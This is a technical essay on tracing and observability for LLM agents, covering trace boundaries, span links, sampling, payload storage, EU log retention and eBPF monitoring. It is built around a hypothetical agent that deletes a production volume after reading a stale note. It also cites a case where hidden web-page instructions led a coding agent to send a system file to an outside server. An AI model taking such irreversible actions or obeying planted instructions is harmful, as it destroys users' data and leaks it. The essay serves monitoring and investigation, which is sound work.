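An agent run may have no clear end. The model decides after each result whether to continue, so nobody knows in advance how long the loop will run or what it will cost, as Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. Work may also continue after a final answer, because the user can come back the next morning with a request that relies on the same history. In other cases, the agent may wait two days for someone's approval. Long-running workflow software had this difficulty before agents did. OpenTelemetry's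 *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* describes workflows that run for hours and resume after a server restarts. An identifier for the whole workflow links the steps, even when long gaps separate them.

Someone therefore has to decide where one trace ends and the next begins. Steinder and Franke say the right unit of observation for agents is undefined, because a single model call is too small and recording the full run is expensive.

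### One trace per turn, task or session

| One trace per | The root span closes when | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| turn | the model call and its tool calls have finished | a single view of the run |
| task | the agent gives its final answer | the connection to earlier and later tasks |
| session | someone decides that the session is over | a dependable end, and often the root span |

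With one trace per turn, the disk-space run becomes twelve short traces. Each is complete within seconds or minutes, and a crash damages only the current one. But the note the agent read at turn 3 and the deletion at turn 9 are now in different traces. An investigator can link them using the conversation identifier, but OpenTelemetry's conventions put that identifier on `chat` spans and not on `execute_tool` spans. A search for it therefore finds the twelve model calls, and the investigator has to open each trace to see the tool calls. A system that keeps only some traces may also have kept turn 9 and discarded turn 3.

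One trace per session has the opposite problem. If the team used disk-helper in the same conversation for three weeks, the root span would stay open the whole time, and if the team then stopped writing, nothing would mark the end. Embrace, which sells monitoring for mobile apps, says many tracing tools also handle very long spans poorly.

For runs that last minutes, one trace per task seems the best default. It keeps a task's turns together, such as turns 3 and 9, and software can recognize when it ends. A task that lasts for days is better split into separate traces at its pauses, with a span link from each new trace to the previous one. New Relic recommends links for workflows that exceed the usual limits on a trace's duration. The session then needs only an identifier, not its own span, and the team's instrumentation adds that identifier to every span, including those for tool calls.

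### When the process crashes first

Suppose disk-helper's process crashes at turn 9, while `delete_volume` is running. OpenTelemetry's standard software exports a span only after it has ended. Nine model calls and eight tool calls have ended by then, so at most 17 spans are saved. The other two, `delete_volume` and the root span, existed only in the crashed process's memory. The storage system runs on other machines and may have deleted the volume anyway, in which case the trace is missing the step that did the damage.

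All 17 surviving spans refer to a parent that never arrived. Embrace notes that they will appear orphaned, if the tracing tool can display them at all. The agent's name and version were lost with the root span. But the last `chat` span has the finish reason `tool_calls` and no tool span follows it, so an investigator can tell that the model requested a tool at turn 9 and look for the request in the tool's own logs.

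Finished spans can also be lost, because programs usually send them in batches. Braintrust's *Traces appear empty or stuck in progress* warns that if a program stops before sending its last batch, the trace may have empty fields or stay "in progress" indefinitely. An "in progress" label is therefore poor evidence that an agent is still running.

Developers have known about the problem for years. arminru (2019) proposed letting OpenTelemetry export spans that had started but not yet ended. Newberg (2024) describes how Embrace worked around the restriction with snapshots of unfinished spans. In 2025, *Visibility Challenge* proposed a component that would export partial spans at intervals. A snapshot every 30 seconds would probably have saved disk-helper's root span, but it could still miss a deletion that started two seconds before the crash.

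Log records suit this case better. In *Spans for long running tasks*, an OpenTelemetry discussion, a developer describes sending events as separate log records that carry the identifiers of the span they belong to. An agent's program could send such a record, with the tool's name, just before each tool call. If the program waits until the record has left the process before making the call, evidence of the attempt survives a crash. This delays each call slightly, which seems acceptable for tools that delete things.

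### Called, came before, influenced

"A led to B" can mean that A called B, that A came before B, or that A's output influenced B. In a web service, all three are usually true at once, because the calling program computes the arguments and then makes the call. The parent link is therefore a fair guide to all three.

In the disk-space run, `read_file` and `delete_volume` are siblings with no edge between them, so the trace doesn't record whether reading the note led to the deletion. The timestamps show that the agent read the note first, but it also searched for large directories, cleared a cache and made five other tool calls before the deletion.

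| Relation | Example from the run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A called B | the agent's program ran `delete_volume` | the parent identifier |
| A came before B | `read_file` ended before `delete_volume` began | timestamps |
| A's output was available to B | the note was in the model's input at turn 9 | the stored input, or the code that assembled it |
| A's output influenced B | the note persuaded the model that data-02 was unused | no direct record |

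Availability is worth separating from influence because the program that assembles the model's input can record exactly which earlier results it included.

Replacing a tree with a graph helps only if the graph has the right edges. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes Graphectory, which turns an agent's raw log into a graph of its actions. The edges record the order of the actions and how the agent moved through the structure of its task. An edge between the note and the deletion would have to come from another source.

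### Linking a step to its inputs

Span links can supply some of the missing edges. A span has at most one parent but can have many links, to spans in the same trace or in others. The later span has to hold the link, because a program can't change a span that has ended. Disk-helper's program would keep the identifiers of each tool span after closing it and attach them to later spans:

```
chat example-model                 turn 9
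  parent: invoke_agent disk-helper
  link:   read_file                turn 3    relation = in_input
  link:   list_volumes             turn 7    relation = in_input
  (six more links, to the other earlier tool results)

execute_tool delete_volume         turn 9
  parent: invoke_agent disk-helper
  link:   chat example-model       turn 9    relation = requested_by
```

The `relation` labels are invented for this example. OpenTelemetry offers only parents and general-purpose links, so each team has to label its own relations. eyakimov-bbg objects to this limitation in *Non-immediate and Non-causal Links between Spans*.

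An investigator can now go from the deletion to the model call that requested it, and from there to the note. But that call also has links to seven other results, because Disk-helper sends the whole history at every turn. Turn *n* therefore has links to *n* − 1 earlier tool results, which makes 0 + 1 + … + 11 = 66 links over twelve turns. The links are all correct, but they don't distinguish the outdated note from a harmless measurement of free space.

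This kind of graph shows what the model could have used, so it is better at ruling causes out than at finding them. If the program had removed the note from the history before turn 9, the note could have affected the deletion only indirectly, for example through something the model wrote while the note was still there.

Software can rarely narrow the list further. In an ordinary program, a tool can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model computes its reply from the entire input without recording which passages mattered. Steinder and Franke want future platforms to trace every output back through reasoning, tool calls and memory retrievals. Tracing through tool calls and retrievals is feasible, but a program can record only what the model wrote about its reasoning. To test whether the note mattered, the team would have to run the agent again without it.

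Exact identifiers are an exception. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed built-in sessions in its 28 July 2026 version. A tool server that needs to keep state between calls can instead return an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes as an argument in a later call. If the identifier is long and random and appears in only one earlier result, software can match the later call to that result with near certainty.

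The name data-02 is less helpful, because it probably appears both in the note and in the list of volumes from turn 7. The model may have taken the name from the list and the claim that the volume was unused from the note. A text match shows where an argument could have come from, but it doesn't explain why the model chose it.

### Carrying the context to a tool

If `delete_volume` runs on a remote tool server, the trace context has to travel with the call. MCP puts it in `_meta`, a field for additional information inside the message:

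```
"params": {
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume": "data-02" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) convention fixes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for passing trace context, with values in the same format as W3C's headers. `baggage` holds extra data that travels with a request. HTTP headers wouldn't always work, because MCP can also connect two programs on one computer without HTTP. Without fixed names, one library might write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` while another looked for `traceparent`, and the trace would break. Cole proposes the same names for the Agent Client Protocol, which would let the same instrumentation work with both protocols.

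Libraries still have to implement the convention. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* adds the context to outgoing tool calls. To read the context on the server side, the library has to patch private parts of version 1 of the `mcp` package, but version 2 passes the context on by itself.

The July version of MCP also changed how a single tool call can look in a trace. A server that needs confirmation, for example before deleting files, now returns a question instead of holding the connection open. The client then repeats the original call with the user's answer, possibly to a different server machine. With the optional Tasks extension, a server can answer a call with a handle for a longer job, so the call's span may close at once while the job runs for hours.

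Repeated calls can mislead an investigator by making one decision look like two. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, if the connection breaks during a call, the client has to send the call again under a new request identifier. Suppose the server deleted data-02 and the connection broke before the reply arrived. The server's log might then contain two deletion requests with different identifiers, although the model issued only one. If both requests carry the context of the same `execute_tool` span, the trace shows that they came from one decision.

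### Carrying the context to another agent

Agents often communicate through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. A calling agent normally can't see the memory or tools of the agent it calls. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends sending the trace context in standard HTTP headers. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes a framework that does this, so the spans of both agents share one trace identifier.

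Splunk sends the context in the metadata of A2A messages instead. Either method works when both sides use it, but an agent that looks only at the headers will miss a context in the metadata and start a new trace. The context can also get lost after it arrives if the receiving program hands the work to another thread without it. Google's engineers solved the same problem for callbacks in Dapper.

Even a correctly joined trace contains only the spans that an investigator is allowed to see. If another company runs the second agent, its spans may stay in that company's storage. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension for this situation. The called agent produces a structured list of its tool calls and calls to other agents, and the caller can nest that list inside its own. The caller can then see calls that it might not otherwise see, but only those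 that the called agent reports.

In IBM's ITOps Observability Studio (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*), an orchestrator receives requests from engineers and sends parts of the work to five specialized agents over A2A. The orchestrator and four of the five agents record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but they don't share a trace context and each writes to its own log. An engineer therefore has to join the logs afterwards to follow a request from one agent to another. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow the request directly.

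In the paper's cost analysis example, the orchestrator calls all five specialized agents, so an engineer investigating a wrong chart would have to join five logs. The paper doesn't list the agent that generates data schemas among those with the recording software, so its part might be missing. If two users had asked similar questions in the same minute, the engineer would have to match the records by time and content, the guesswork that Dapper's identifiers made unnecessary.

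### A study of messages between agents

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) avoid that guesswork in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. Their tool, llmmas-otel, records one span when an agent sends a message and another when the second agent receives it. The sender puts the trace context into the message, and the receiver restores it and records the relation between the two spans.

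Both spans can also record a message identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the text. If the hashes differ, the message changed on the way, and an investigator can detect this without storing the message. Matching hashes show that the second agent received the text, but not that it acted on it.

The tool can also cause faults on purpose by delaying, dropping or shortening a message, making a tool call time out, or returning a malformed reply from the model. The affected span keeps its place in the trace and gains attributes that describe the fault, so a researcher can compare it with the same span in a normal run.

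Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times under three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay at the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay to a message from the planner to the coder. They did this with a small two-agent demonstration and with ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test software. They measured amplification, which is the extra running time divided by the length of the delay.

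| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, runs with a one-second delay took an average of 48 or 59 seconds longer. Seyedghorban and colleagues take this as a sign that a small disturbance can cascade through later messages and model calls, but the measurements don't establish that. A pause doesn't change any text the agents read, so it should add about one second unless it triggers a time limit or a retry. ChatDev's running time also varies without an added delay, because the models may take a different path each time, and the paper doesn't report how much the fault-free runs differed from one another.

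The medians add to the doubt because they are far below the means, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the average. The message delay has the higher mean but the lower median, so it is unclear which delay does more harm. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would be a simple check. If their running times also differed by 40 seconds, the reported amplification could be ordinary variation between runs.

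The experiment shows that the tool works on an existing multi-agent system, but it is still unclear whether the tool helps people find causes. A shortened message would be a more informative fault to test, because it changes what the second agent reads.

### Parallel, scheduled and remembered work

A single parent is also not enough when several agents work at once. Suppose disk-helper sent three sub-agents to inspect three servers and then asked the model to combine their reports. The three sub-agents fit under the main agent's span, but the final model call depends on all three. Datadog recommends span links when several operations converge on one, so the final call would have one parent and a link to each of the three sub-agents.

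Time order is less informative about parallel work. If two sub-agents start together, neither one's final report can have affected the other's first decision. But one may have changed a shared file that the other read partway through its run. Investigators can see this from the spans for the write and the read only if those spans record which file each agent used, and preferably which version.

When an agent schedules work for later, that work should have its own trace, linked to the span that scheduled it. If disk-helper arranges on Thursday to check the server again on Friday, the Thursday trace should close when Thursday's task ends. The scheduler can store the trace and span identifiers with the job, so that Friday's root span can link back to the span that scheduled it. SigNoz's *Span Links* recommends such links for queues and scheduled jobs, where related spans are in separate traces.

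Information from an earlier session is harder to follow, because usually nothing calls the later session. An agent may save a sentence in a memory store in March, and another session may retrieve it in June. The two can be linked only if the store keeps the identifiers of the span that recorded the write. The June `retrieval` span can then link to the March span, if the March trace still exists. If a person wrote the sentence, as may have happened with the note about data-02, there is no earlier span to link to, and the store can only record who wrote it and when.

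### Old information and late failures

Steinder and Franke call the delay between a cause and its visible effect "temporal displacement". In their example, an agent reads a stale memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. Huo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. The step numbers are illustrative, and neither paper measures how often such delays occur or how long they usually are.

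The mechanism is plausible because reading an outdated record produces no error, and an agent that resends its history gives the model that record again at every later turn. The record does no harm until the model makes a decision that depends on it. In the disk-space run, that took six turns, and the loss might have gone unnoticed in production for some time after that. An investigator who started from the first alarm and looked only at the last few steps would find a successful deletion, followed by a measurement and a summary.

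However, agents differ in how long they keep old text. Many programs shorten a long history by replacing early turns with a summary. The summary may leave out a stale record and end its influence. Or it may turn "the note lists data-02 as unused" into "data-02 is unused", which drops the source and makes the claim look more certain. A program that writes summaries should therefore link each one to the spans it covers.

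Steinder and Franke also want traces to include the freshness of each memory record. A date would help, but a record's age is a weak test of its accuracy. A two-year-old description of a server may still be right, while the note about data-02 became wrong the day production began using the volume, even though its text hadn't changed. An investigator needs the storage system's history as well as the agent's trace to find out when that happened.

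## Choosing what to keep

An investigator can use a trace only if it still exists, and the team may have deleted it or never stored it. Large web services drop most of their traces because there are so many. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mint*, report that one e-commerce system at Alibaba produced between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day in early 2024. (A pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes.)

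Agents usually handle far fewer requests than a web shop, but each run contains much more text, some of it private. Choosing which traces to keep is therefore easier for most teams that run agents than choosing which prompts, replies and tool results to store with them.

### Head, tail and adaptive sampling

Sampling means keeping only some traces. A "sampled" trace is one the system keeps, but OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* warns that people sometimes use the word for the traces they throw away.

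With head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives. The first service usually computes the decision from the trace identifier and passes it to the other services in the trace header's sampled flag, so the system keeps either the whole trace or none of it. This adds little overhead, because a request that isn't sampled produces almost no trace data. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives Jaeger's default sampling rate as 0.1% and reports that some production systems keep only 0.001% of traces. The weakness of head sampling is that the system decides before anything has gone wrong, so it can't selectively keep the traces of requests that fail.

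Tail sampling waits until most of the spans have arrived and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error or took longer than two seconds. So every service must record and send everything, including the traces that the system will discard. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, tail sampling with OpenTelemetry halved the number of requests an application could handle. The samplers also have to hold all unfinished traces, which according to OpenTelemetry can take dozens or even hundreds of machines.

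Adaptive sampling adjusts the sampling rate to the traffic to meet a target set by the operator. If the target is ten traces per second, a service with 10,000 requests per second keeps one trace in 1,000, and a service with eight requests per second keeps them all. Google was introducing this method when Sigelman and colleagues wrote about Dapper, because a single rate for the whole company missed important events in quieter services. Dapper stores the rate with each trace, so an analyst can count a trace kept at one in 1,000 as about 1,000 requests.

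### What tracing cost Google

Sigelman and colleagues measured how tracing affected a web search cluster at different sampling rates:

| Requests traced | Change in average latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| all | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

Tracing every search made the average response 16.3% slower, which Google's search engineers would not have accepted. Tracing 1 search in 1,024 had no measurable effect, and the small apparent improvement was within the experimental error of 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput. Writing the spans to local disk added the most overhead.

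Even the sampled traces came to more than a terabyte a day, so Dapper sampled them again before writing them to the central store. The collection software turned each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace if the number fell below a threshold. All the spans of a trace share its identifier, so the software kept or discarded them together. An engineer could change the threshold in one configuration file, whereas changing the first sampling rate meant updating programs all over Google.

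### Patterns that recur, and incidents that don't

New users of Dapper often worried that such low sampling rates would spoil their analyses. Sigelman and colleagues replied that any notable pattern that appears once in a busy service will appear thousands of times, so a small sample will contain it.

The arithmetic supports them. If the system keeps each trace with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of keeping at least one of *n* occurrences is

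1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1/1,024, this gives:

| Occurrences | Chance of keeping at least one | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

A pattern has to occur about 3,070 times before the chance of having at least one trace of it reaches 95%. A search engine reaches that count quickly. The disk-space run happened once, so the chance of having its trace would be about one in a thousand. Sigelman and colleagues made their claim only for high-volume services, and they say that a service with dozens of requests per second has low enough traffic to trace every request.

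Recurring faults are also less likely to leave a recurring pattern in agent traces. A hundred web requests that hit the same bug will leave similar traces, but in a hundred agent runs that rely on the same outdated note, the model may take a different route each time, and only a few runs may end in a deletion.

### When every span reports success

Tail sampling can keep a single rare trace, but only if something in the trace marks it as unusual. Nothing marks the disk-space run this way. None of its 24 spans has an error type, it took four minutes, which is ordinary for such a task, and its token counts look normal. Rules based on errors and delays would discard it along with the runs that freed disk space harmlessly.

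Tail samplers can also decide too early. Zhang and colleagues say that they typically wait only ten seconds for a trace's spans to arrive. Ten seconds into a four-minute run, disk-helper would probably not have read the note, let alone deleted anything. A team can lengthen the wait, but then the sampler has to hold the spans of every open run for longer.

A rule that keeps every trace containing `delete_volume` would work if the sampler waits for that span before deciding. The rule selects for a consequential action and applies whether or not the action succeeds. But someone has to list the dangerous tools in advance, and the rule misses any deletion that the agent carries out through a general shell tool.

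Zhang and colleagues propose Hindsight, a system with less overhead than tail sampling, and compare it to a car's dash-cam. Each machine writes all its trace data to its own memory and sends it to the central store only when a trigger, such as an error, fires. Otherwise new data soon overwrites the old. The researchers limit the method to problems that a program can detect soon after the cause, and they expect tens of seconds of stored data to be enough. The owners of data-02 might not notice their loss for hours, and by then new data would probably have overwritten the trace.

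Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, but its analysts still often looked for traces it had discarded. Huang and colleagues report that an average of 27.17% of trace queries over 30 days found nothing. On 25 March 2024, for instance, analysts needed particular requests from 21 March that nothing could have marked as interesting at the time.

Their remedy, Mint, keeps a reduced record of every request. It separates what many traces have in common, such as the order of services or the form of a database query, from what varies, such as a customer number. It stores the common part for all requests and the varying part only for sampled ones. This cut storage to an average of 2.7% of its original size. Agent runs would probably compress less well, because the model varies the order of the steps. Mint would also drop the name of the deleted volume from unsampled traces, because the name belongs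 to the varying part.

*Trace Sampling 2.0*, a 2025 proposal, would instead drop individual spans within a trace. This would help with an agent only if the software could recognize which spans are safe to lose, but a `read_file` span at turn 3 looks as routine as any other.

### Most agent teams can keep every trace

Google sampled traces because tracing slowed its services and filled its storage. Neither problem is serious for an agent's spans. Creating all 24 spans of the four-minute disk-space run would take about four microseconds at Dapper's speeds. The spans would fill about 10 kilobytes at Dapper's average of 426 bytes each. Modern agent spans carry more attributes, but even at ten times the size, a thousand runs a day would produce only about 100 megabytes.

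Other agents' runs are similar in size. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agent runs, puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run of a database agent.

OpenTelemetry suggests that teams consider sampling once they reach about 1,000 traces per second (86 million a day), and avoid it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling language model and agent calls at all. For recording names, times and token counts, this is good advice for nearly everyone.

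A company with millions of agent runs a day may still have to sample, and it should then sample by session rather than by trace. Suppose each turn has its own trace and the company keeps a random 10% of traces. The chance of keeping both turn 3, where disk-helper reads the note, and turn 9, where it deletes the volume, is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the company instead applies Dapper's threshold method to the session identifier, it keeps or discards both turns together, and the chance of keeping them is 10%.

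### Why payloads are off by default

Dapper stored no payloads, although Sigelman and colleagues accepted that patterns in them might explain some slow requests. A payload could contain information that the engineers debugging a service had no right to see, and Google treated security and privacy as non-negotiable.

OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and replies opt-in because of the text's size, storage costs, privacy regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data.

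The privacy case for limiting what is stored is stronger for agents than for most web services. A user may paste a customer's complaint or a medical letter into a prompt, and a tool may return a whole file with a password in it. Because disk-helper resends its history at every turn, a password in the tool result from turn 2 would appear in ten later inputs, where anyone with access to the trace store could read it.

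Investigators also need payloads more for agents than for web services. Fixed interfaces and program logic largely determine what one web service sends to another, as *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out, while an agent's inputs and outputs are new at each step. A developer with the source code and a timing trace can often work out what a web service sent, but can't work out what disk-helper's model wrote at turn 9 unless the text was recorded.

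Huo and colleagues observe that a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Nobody knows in advance which tokens will matter, so this is not a reason to store less. In the disk-space run, the part that mattered was a note of about 800 tokens, and before the loss nothing distinguished it from the other tool results.

OpenTelemetry's default is right for a library, whose developers can't know who will read the traces. But it is a poor final setting for an agent that can delete data, send messages or spend money, because the team usually can't recover the text after an incident.

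For production systems with sensitive or bulky text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only references to it on the spans. An on-call engineer can then see the names and times of all the steps, while the text store has its own access rules. Recording the text directly on the spans suits test environments better, and long messages may exceed a tracing tool's size limits.

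OpenTelemetry lets developers supply a hook, a function that receives the text of each model call and uploads it. The hook should run whether or not the system samples the trace, so a team that keeps 1% of its traces may still be storing all of its prompts. For the other 99% of traces, the span that referred to the text is gone, so nobody can find the text unless the hook saved the trace identifier with it.

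### How the text grows

The invented run had small inputs, totaling 42,500 tokens. Suppose instead that disk-helper reads longer files, so the first input has 6,000 tokens and each turn adds 4,000. The input at turn 12 then has 50,000 tokens. If the team stores all 12 inputs in full, it stores 336,000 tokens, even though the last input contains everything in the earlier ones.

In general, let the first input have *a* tokens and let each turn add *b*. The input at turn *k* is *a* + (*k* − 1)*b*. Adding up *n* turns gives

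total = *na* + *b* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The last input is *a* + (*n* − 1)*b*. The total includes an *n*² term, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples the stored text but only doubles the last input. For large *n*, storing every input takes about *n*/2 times as much space as storing the last one.

The table compares a run of 12 turns with a run of 200, assuming four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English text. The 200-turn run has 400 spans (200 model calls, 199 tool calls and the root).

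| Stored | 12 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| spans at 426 bytes each | 10 KB | 170 KB |
| every input in full | 336,000 tokens, 1.3 MB | 80.8 million tokens, 323 MB |
| last input only | 50,000 tokens, 0.2 MB | 802,000 tokens, 3.2 MB |

The longer run has 17 times as many turns and 240 times as much text. Its inputs take up about 1,900 times as much space as Dapper-sized spans would. Many programs would summarize the history long before it reached 802,000 tokens, which would slow the growth.

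Storage cost is a weak reason for a team to discard its payloads. Huang and colleagues use a storage price of 50 cents per gibibyte a month. At that price, a team with a thousand 200-turn runs a day would pay about $4,500 a month to keep every input for 30 days, or about $45 if it stored each piece of text only once. Both sums are small compared with the cost of the model calls, which would be $8 per run, or about $240,000 a month, even at an assumed ten cents per million input tokens.

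### Storing each message once

Keeping only the last input would save most of the space, but it fails if the program shortened the history along the way or crashed before the last turn. A safer method stores each message under its hash. Before saving a message, the program checks whether the store already has that hash. The `chat` span then needs only a list of hashes:

```
chat example-model    turn 3
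  input: h1 h2 h3 h4 h5 h6

chat example-model    turn 4
  input: h1 h2 h3 h4 h5 h6 h7 h8    # h8 is the outdated note
```

Here `h1` and `h2` stand for the instructions and the user's request, and each turn adds the model's reply and a tool result. To see what the model received at turn 9, an investigator looks up that turn's hashes in order. The list also shows whether the note was still in the input.

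The lists also grow quadratically, though they start much smaller. After *n* turns they contain *n*(*n* + 1) hashes, which is 156 for 12 turns and 40,200 for 200. At 32 bytes each, the longer run needs 1.3 megabytes of hashes for 3.2 megabytes of text. A program can avoid this growth by recording a reference to the previous turn's list plus the two new hashes. It then writes out a full list only when it has edited or summarized the history. The model's final answer needs its own entry, because no later input contains it.

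The match has to be exact. If the program puts the current time into its instructions, their hash changes every turn and the store fills with near-copies. Moving the time into a separate short message solves this.

A hash doesn't hide a short secret either. Someone who has the hash of a message containing only a four-digit code can compute the hashes of all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matches, so the program should remove secrets before it computes the hash. Storing each message only once makes later deletion easier, since the password from turn 2 is then in one place instead of ten. But two sessions may share a message, so routine clean-up has to check that no other trace still uses a message before deleting it.

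### Log retention under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to keep logs, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety law. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

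The duties cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires them to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Data protection law can override both periods.

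Article 12 doesn't mention prompts or replies. It gives a detailed list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, a provider has to judge whether names and times are enough to identify risks, and for an agent they often won't be.

An agent that tidies a test server would probably not count as high-risk, so disk-helper's team could set its own retention period. The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to keep the data the Office needs to check compliance. A team that might receive such an order needs a way to stop automatic deletion.

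### A procedure for deciding

The choices about sampling, redaction, access and retention depend on one another, and a team can make them in this order:

1. **List the consequential tools.** These are the ones that delete, send, pay or change permissions. Keep every trace that could contain one. If the volume makes sampling unavoidable, sample the remaining traffic by session.

2. **Measure a week of real runs.** Count the turns, the size of the first input and the growth per turn, and put them into the formula above. The longest runs matter most, because one run of 200 turns holds as much input text as 240 runs of 12.

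3. **Decide where the text goes.** The arguments of consequential tools are usually short, so they can go on the spans unless they contain private data. With `data-02` on the `delete_volume` span, an engineer could identify the lost volume in minutes without opening any prompts. The other payloads go into a separate store, under their hashes.

4. **Redact before anything leaves the agent's process.** Delete passwords and keys outright. Replace personal details with consistent placeholders, such as `customer_1`, so that an investigator can still tell that turns 3 and 9 concern the same person. Then test the rules on an old failure. A rule that masks anything resembling a server name might turn `data-02` into `[removed]` both in the note and in the deletion, and the connection between them would disappear.

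5. **Separate the permissions.** Engineers on call need the spans. A smaller group can open the payloads for a specific incident, and the store should record who opened what.

6. **Set the retention periods by how late problems come to light.** Google's engineers wanted two weeks of traces, which suits slow web pages. An agent with a long-term memory can act in June on something it saved in March, so its team needs several months of spans and, if possible, of the text behind the memories. A year for spans and 90 days for other payloads would be a reasonable start. Teams with high-risk systems in the EU should plan for at least six months of logs.

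7. **Make it easy to stop deletion.** When someone opens an incident, the team should at once preserve the trace, every trace linked to it and all the payloads they refer to. The hold should include the storage system's own logs, which may expire sooner than the agent's traces.

Finally, the team should pick a run from a month ago and try to reconstruct what the model received at one turn. A missing key, a broken reference or a redaction rule that removes too much is much easier to fix during this test than after the loss of a production volume.

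## Recording actions that the agent's own instrumentation misses

Dapper's traces were nearly complete because almost every Google program did its work through a few instrumented libraries. An agent with a command line can work outside such libraries. The agent framework records the tool call that runs a command, but the command can start any program on the machine, and most of those programs contain no tracing code.

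Suppose disk-helper had no `delete_volume` tool. At turn 9 it runs a script, `cleanup.sh`, which searches for old build files, deletes them, and then calls the storage system over the network to delete data-02. The trace gets one span:

```
execute_tool run_command    turn 9    6.2 s    success
```

If the team captures payloads, the investigator also has the command, `bash cleanup.sh`, and whatever the script printed. The trace still has no entries for the processes the script started, the files it removed or the machine it contacted.

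Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, recorded a workload with two tools. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring program on the same machine, which the agent hadn't started, then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, an application tracing tool, recorded the agent's steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden, which records operating system events, reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, but it recorded no prompts or model calls. The researchers designed the workload to include activity by a program the agent hadn't started, so the test confirms that application tracing can miss such activity, but it doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

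### How AgentSight joins the two kinds of record

On Linux, programs start processes, open files and make network connections through the kernel. A kernel feature called eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to these events. The kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it, to make sure it will finish and use memory safely.

Such a record shows that a process named `curl` contacted the storage system, but not which of the model's replies led to it. AgentSight tries to supply that connection. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a method that needs no changes to the agent's code:

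1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. AgentSight then reassembles replies that arrived in pieces.
2. A second eBPF program records process starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel passes on only the events of the agent's process and its descendants.
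3. AgentSight links events to model replies by three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.
4. A second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment of anything suspicious.

For `cleanup.sh`, the first signal would link `curl` to disk-helper. The second would fail if the script called the storage system five seconds after the model's reply. The third would work if the reply contained the storage system's address, but not if the script read the address from a configuration file.

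The signals can also all point to the wrong reply. Suppose disk-helper started a slow clean-up in the background at turn 8, and the clean-up was still deleting files when the reply at turn 9 arrived. Those deletions come from a descendant of the agent and occur within half a second of the turn 9 reply, but the turn 8 reply caused them.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". Their evidence is three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, 3,153 events from six coding agents showed that they were waiting for one another's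 locked files. These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues report no rate of wrong or missed matches, so an investigator doesn't know how likely any single link is to be wrong.

### Work that outlives the agent

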